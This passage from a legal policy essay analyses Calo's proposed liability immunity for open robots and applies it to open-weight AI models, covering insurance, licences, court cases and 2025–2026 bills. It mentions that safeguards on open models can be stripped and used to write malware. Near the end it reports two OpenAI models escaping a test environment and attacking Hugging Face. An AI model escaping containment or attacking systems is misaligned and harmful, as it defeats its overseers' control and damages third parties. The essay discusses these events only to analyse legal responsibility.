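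Hubbard objected that protecting sellers will not encourage innovation if buyers have to bear the cost instead. The open robot from the previous section sells for $1,500 and causes an average of $300 of injuries. The buyer pays $1,800 in total whether the maker compensates the victims and raises the price or the owner pays a $300 insurance premium. If insurers have no claims data and demand $900, they will demand it from owners too. Insuring owners does have the advantage that the premium can depend on what each owner does. An insurer can charge careful owners less, whereas a maker has to spread the cost of reckless owners over every buyer.

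If neither makers nor owners pay for injuries, the victims bear the cost, and Hubbard asked why they should subsidise robots that benefit other people. He was writing about victims of defective robots, some of whom could still sue under Calo's terms. If "entirely" is the standard, his question applies most strongly to people like the visitor with the broken wrist.

Insurance would only partly solve this problem. Calo never specified what kind of policy he meant. Hubbard took it to be liability insurance, which pays only when the owner is legally responsible, so it would not help the neighbour whose fence was knocked down by a carefully supervised robot. A no-fault policy would fill that gap by covering any injury the robot caused. But somebody would have to decide which injuries count, who can claim and how much to pay, and Hubbard complained that people who propose no-fault schemes tend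 to leave those questions unanswered.

Hubbard also observed that broad immunities usually come with safety regulation and some alternative compensation for victims. Childhood vaccines, for example, have a no-fault compensation scheme. In a footnote, Calo cited vaccine makers' immunity as a way of getting a needed product made, but he did not mention the compensation. His other precedents also tie immunity to regulation. Gun manufacturers must hold a federal licence to qualify for PLCAA, and GARA covers only aircraft with federal certification. Insurance would supply some of the missing compensation, but Calo proposed no regulator to check open robots before sale. He hoped that standards would develop while the immunity was in force. Makers would therefore face reduced liability and little regulation in the early years, when people knew least about the risks.

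Immunity for one type of robot also puts the others at a disadvantage, which Hubbard thought could stifle the innovation it was meant to promote. A company with a safer closed design might lose sales to an open rival that did not have to pay for accidents. Calo could reply that open platforms already face a disadvantage, because their makers risk being blamed for other people's programs and parts. That reply is fair only if the risk is large, and there is little evidence that the risk keeps companies from building open robots. Hubbard expected competitors to oppose such a bill, along with consumer groups and perhaps unions worried about jobs.

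### Cooper's licence

Diana Cooper's Ethical Robot License would not require an act of Congress. Besides dividing liability and banning weapons, the 2013 draft forbids building robots that can defend themselves or giving robots certain police functions, such as surveillance and interrogation. According to Robohub, it also restricts some military uses and requires designers to set robots by default to collect personal information only from people who opt in.

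An owner who built the robotic spring gun would breach this licence, whereas Calo's proposal has no rule against building one. Cooper's central register would also help with problems that Calo left unsolved. Its record of who had modified what would make it easier to tell a bad platform from a bad attachment, and insurers could use it to adjust premiums. The register would work only if owners kept their entries up to date, and those most likely to cause trouble have the least reason to do so.

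The licence would protect makers much less than a statute would, because bystanders never agreed to it. A maker could ask users to promise to reimburse it for bystanders' claims, but it could recover only what the users could pay. At the conference where Cooper presented the licence, Brad Templeton said that open-source communities may not welcome new restrictions because they value the freedom to share and modify technology. Robohub reported that Cooper agreed the licence needed more work and would not stop people from doing what it forbids.

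## The argument applied to open AI models

In *A Section 230 for the “Makers” Movement* (Technology Liberation Front, March 2016), the policy analyst Adam Thierer called on Congress to protect makers of general-purpose devices roughly as Section 230 protects websites. He quoted the terms of Calo's proposal at length and called them "entirely convincing". Thierer wanted the immunity for robots first, then for 3D printers and perhaps eventually for virtual-reality headsets, because he thought a single statute for all general-purpose technologies would attract too many opponents. He also discussed the compensation scheme for vaccine injuries, which Calo had left out, but expected that most of these technologies would not need a similar scheme.

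Thierer did not discuss AI models, and the writers who discuss them draw less on Calo. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma thank him for comments in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), but they do not cite *Open Robotics* in their discussion of liability. Dean Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, on Hyperdimensional, and AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) both defend limits on liability without mentioning Calo. The arguments in these two essays resemble his, but nothing shows that they came from him.

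### Platform or software

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, other people can download, run and modify. A general-purpose open-weight language model looks a lot like Calo's open robot, because it has no set function and outsiders can write programs that run on it. It has no hardware to swap, but people can retrain its weights, which changes the model itself much as a new gripper changes a robot. According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Calo hoped to see this kind of outside tinkering in robotics, and with open-weight models it happened without a special immunity.

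But a model is also software, and Calo declined to protect software developers. Suppose the owner of an open robot installs a downloaded model to control it, and the robot scalds a guest. Calo's proposal would protect the robot's maker, because third-party software caused the injury, but the guest could still sue the model's developer.

Calo excluded software developers because they could foresee their programs' risks and would gain from open platforms anyway. Neither reason fits base models well. The risks of a lawn-mowing program are much easier to foresee than those of a model that other people will adapt for medicine, customer service and robots. Open platforms help a company whose model runs on other people's robots, but not one whose model others build on. His reasoning therefore favours treating a general-purpose base model as a platform and a model trained for one task as software,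 although his text, which is about machines with moving parts, supports either answer.

If a base model is a platform, the immunity might also cover companies that keep their weights secret. Calo did not require platforms to be open source, and a company that lets outsiders build apps on its model over the internet has a general-purpose product that accepts third-party software. But such a company has a weaker claim to protection because it can watch for misuse and cut off dangerous users, which a developer cannot do once people have downloaded its model.

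Nobel and colleagues object to a simple division between open and closed AI. They split an AI system into eight components, including computing power, training data, weights and the standing instructions given to a model, each of which can be more or less open. A developer might publish the weights and keep the training data secret, as DeepSeek has done. Outsiders can then build on the model, which was what mattered to Calo, but they cannot inspect the data for the source of a flaw. Shifting all the blame to users is harder to justify when the developer has withheld what they would need to find the problem.

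### Three injuries

Suppose a clinic retrains an open-weight model on its own records and uses it to suggest drug doses. The model suggests a dangerous dose, a doctor follows it, and the patient is badly hurt. If the base model counts as a platform, its developer is immune because the injury came from a change the clinic made. The patient could still sue the clinic and the doctor. If the model counts as software, the developer has no immunity. The patient would still have to show that something was wrong with the model before the clinic changed it, and the rule that protects makers of sound components might defeat the claim.

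An investigator can remove a robot's new gripper and examine it separately, but can't do the same with retraining, which changes the original model's own weights. The original weights are still public, though, so either side can put the same question to both models. If the original suggests the dangerous dose twice in a thousand tries and the retrained version does so 300 times, the retraining probably caused the error. If both do so 300 times, the flaw was probably already in the original model, and the patient could argue that the injury was "clearly related" to the platform's design. If the test is Calo's stricter word, "entirely", the developer might still avoid liability by blaming the clinic's decision to use the model for doses.

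Suppose somebody downloads the model and, without changing it, asks how to clean a bathroom. It recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, and the fumes injure the user. Calo's immunity would not protect the developer. If the model is a platform, his exception for unmodified products applies, and if it is software, the immunity never covered its developer. The user would still need a valid claim, and a court might treat the answer as information, like the encyclopedia's advice about mushrooms, rather than as a product.

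Few real cases will be this simple. If another company had put the model into a household-advice app and written instructions for it, the developer could argue that those instructions were third-party software and claim the immunity.

Safeguards raise a harder problem. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users of an open-weight model can undo that training, sometimes "with trivial ease", as AI Frontiers concedes. Suppose a criminal does so and uses the model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If the model is a platform, the developer is immune, because Calo's terms cover modifications and unlawful uses. The patient's family would reply that a safeguard so easy to remove is itself a design flaw. The developer would probably answer, as Nobel and colleagues describe, that nobody can put permanent safeguards into a system that people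 are meant to modify. If that is right, the family is objecting to the decision to release the weights, and an immunity for openness would do little to protect developers if it allowed that objection.

The family would have a better case if the developer had neglected a precaution that survives retraining. Retraining can remove a model's refusals, while a force limit in a robot's motors can work whatever program is running. But a developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, and a model that never learned that material is harder to misuse. A suit over the failure to remove it would concern the platform's own design, for which Calo wanted makers to stay liable. If the model counts as software, the family would not need this argument to get past the immunity, and the developer could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the removal of its safeguards.

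Calo's suggestion that owners carry insurance would not help in this last case, because a criminal with a stripped model is unlikely to be insured or easy to find. The developer also cannot withdraw the model once copies circulate.

### Who pays for a free model

A robot maker can often raise its price to cover the injuries it has to pay for. A laboratory that gives its model away can't do this, so liability is more likely to stop it from releasing a model that would do more good than harm. This strengthens Calo's argument about innovation.

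Suppose a free model would bring its users $50 million in benefits and cause $5 million in injuries, all through copies that users had modified. By spending $1 million on cleaning the training data, the laboratory could prevent $3 million of those injuries. The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | What the laboratory pays | Injuries | Net benefit if it releases the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $3 million | $2 million | $47 million |
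| Negligence | $1 million | $2 million | $47 million |
| Immunity | nothing | $5 million | $45 million |

Under strict liability, the laboratory would clean the data and pay for the remaining injuries. Under negligence, it would clean the data but owe nothing for those injuries, because it had taken reasonable care. With immunity, it would have no financial reason to clean the data. Negligence is therefore better than immunity if the laboratory is willing to spend $1 million, plus the cost of defending lawsuits, on a product that earns nothing. If those costs would make it withhold the model, immunity is far better, because the model would otherwise provide no benefit.

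The argument is weaker for companies that profit from free models in other ways. Nobel and colleagues point out that some firms release weights but charge for cloud services or for help with retraining. AI Frontiers accepts that firms with lucrative side businesses may be the only ones willing to give away the most advanced models. These firms can pay for injuries out of their other income, although they might still decide a release isn't worth it. Universities, nonprofits and hobbyists have a stronger claim to protection.

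Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a similar concern about benefits that go to other people, but uses it to defend negligence. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for harm however much the model benefits others. Under negligence, a developer is liable only if it behaved unreasonably, so a court can take those benefits into account. In the example, a victim might argue that the laboratory should never have released the model. A court could answer that withholding it would have prevented $2 million of injuries but forgone $50 million in benefits.

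Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability, but with qualifications. He wants courts to let some plaintiffs reach a jury without direct proof of carelessness, for example when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it. He also worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since what they find could help a plaintiff. Immunity might ease developers' fear of lawsuits, but it would also remove a reason to fix the risks they find. To address the problem, he proposes regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts checking developers' work.

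In *Tainted Source Code*, Bryan Choi (2025), a law professor at the University of Colorado, rejects the idea that giving something away should reduce the giver's responsibility. He compares donated software to donated food and blood, and argues that a donor's charitable motive makes no difference to liability under the common law, though legislatures have created limited safe harbours. One of his examples is XZ Utils, a data-compression tool maintained by one unpaid volunteer and installed on hundreds of millions of computers. Over about three years, attackers using false names gained the volunteer's trust, took control of the project and hid a back door in an update. Another volunteer happened to notice the back door before it spread widely.

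Choi extends the argument to AI in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026). He says that special treatment for open-source models rests on charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from injury suits. In his view, the public benefits of a donated model do not outweigh the usual reasons for requiring care. This is a good objection to the view that generosity deserves immunity, but Calo based his argument on innovation, and the companies he wanted to protect sold robots for profit. Choi would also object less to Calo's terms than to a full exemption, since Calo would leave developers liable for a careless design. They would disagree about cases where a criminal strips a model's safeguards and the developer could reasonably have done more to prevent the harm.

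David Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, directly challenges the claim about innovation in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025). He finds little evidence that open generative AI benefits society more than proprietary AI does. Much of his article concerns copyright, privacy and breach of contract, which Calo's proposal barely addresses. But Atkinson's safe harbour would protect only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions, so it would exclude the commercial platform makers whom Calo most wanted to help. Neither Choi nor Atkinson presents his argument as a reply to Calo.

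### Whether liability discourages open models

Calo predicted that liability would push companies toward closed designs. Nobel and colleagues suggest that existing law may instead push AI developers toward openness. A developer that publishes powerful weights "as is" gives up control over them, and can then argue that it was not a close enough cause of any later harm. Open-source licences almost always disclaim liability, and the economic loss doctrine gives further protection. Once a model has spread, it may also be impossible to trace an injury to one person. Nobel and colleagues conclude that the most irreversible kind of openness may carry the least legal risk. By contrast, a company that publishes its safety tests and operating records creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it.

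An AI Frontiers essay argues nearly the opposite, that developers of closed models can comply more easily with uncertain liability rules because they can monitor their users, while open developers have no custody of their models. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Nobel and colleagues describe the common law, whereas the essay is mainly about bills in states such as California and New York that would codify or expand liability for misuse and modification by third parties. Such rules could produce the effect Calo feared, but the essay's examples of caution are weak evidence that they already have. When Meta suggested that it might withhold its most capable models, it cited "novel safety concerns" and did not mention lawsuits.

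Nobel and colleagues want the law to penalise reckless releases of dangerous components and protect disclosures that help outsiders check a model. They also consider making hosting sites liable for foreseeable misuse and requiring users to read the available safety documents before relying on a model. They warn that a blunt rule could ruin small developers who cannot afford litigation. The First Amendment may also protect the publication of model weights, a defence that would do little for a company selling robots. However, Rozenshtein has argued elsewhere that there is no general right to distribute weights.

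Ball, who wants to protect innovation, doubts that software's traditional freedom from tort suits will survive AI, and is not sure that it should. He suggests that developers could earn a safe harbour by meeting industry standards, or accept a regulator in exchange for limits on liability. A more unusual idea is to shield companies from tort claims if they join a system of contracts that AI systems would negotiate with each customer according to the risk. Developers would have to give something in return under all of these proposals, whereas Calo's immunity would have come with few conditions beyond openness. The contracts would work poorly for open-weight models, because someone who downloads a free model may never negotiate anything. One reader also objected that contracts do not settle what a careless developer owes to an injured third party. Ball had allowed for contracts that compensated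 third parties, but did not intend the system to cover catastrophes.

### The law in December 2026

American courts have begun to apply products liability to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Ramakrishnan counts among the first major batch of tort suits over general-purpose models, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, as opposed to the ideas and expressions in its output. She also let the mother sue Google as a component supplier, because the complaint alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in building its models into the app. The judge did not decide whether the companies were liable, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

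The part about Google matters most for open models, but it threatens their developers less than it might seem to. A company that publishes a model's weights has a good argument that it took no part in designing an app built on the model if it never heard of the app. That argument will not help if the model was defective when the company released it.

The European Union has gone further by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and imposes liability without fault. Choi quotes its exemption for free and open-source software supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". Ball therefore overstated the exemption when he wrote that the European rules do not apply to open-source software or to AI. A volunteer who posts a model would normally be exempt, but a company that supplies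 one as part of its business may not be.

Calo's immunity depends on who caused the injury, whereas this exemption depends on whether the supplier was doing business. Another rule in the directive is closer to his idea. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer. In the drug-dose example, a company that retrained the model and sold it to clinics could be liable in its own right.

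The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people bring federal products liability claims over AI systems. PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview* says the bill would make companies that deploy a system liable if they substantially modify it or intentionally misuse it, which resembles Calo's division of responsibility. But PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, says the limit on developers' strict liability applies when a deployer makes a major "unauthorized" change. An open licence usually authorises changes, so developers who invite modification might get the least protection. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026.

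Other members of Congress have tried to protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish specified information about their models. Congress had passed no general safe harbour by August 2026. That month, Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) described a law on non-consensual intimate images as the main AI-specific federal statute so far.

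### Calo on AI cyberattacks

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The news agency AFP asked Calo who was responsible, in a story that eNCA published as *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* He doubted that a criminal case would succeed, because the company would have to have been at least reckless. He described recklessness as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. The usual definition is less demanding and requires only the conscious disregard of a serious risk.

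Calo thought civil suits had better prospects, at least in future. OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but the next company would find it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable "now that it's begun to happen". He told Axios that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they saw the technology as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence. He thought negligence liability could still push companies to improve their testing and controls, as it had in computer security.

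These comments are consistent with his 2011 proposal. The immunity would not cover the incident, because OpenAI was testing its own models and no outsider had modified them or chosen how to use them. But his point about foreseeability also applies to open-weight models, since developers now know that some users will remove the safeguards.

Members of Congress have so far responded by proposing more liability. In September 2026, Rozen (2026) reported talks on a bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products (*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's position put him at odds with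 much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). A week later Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
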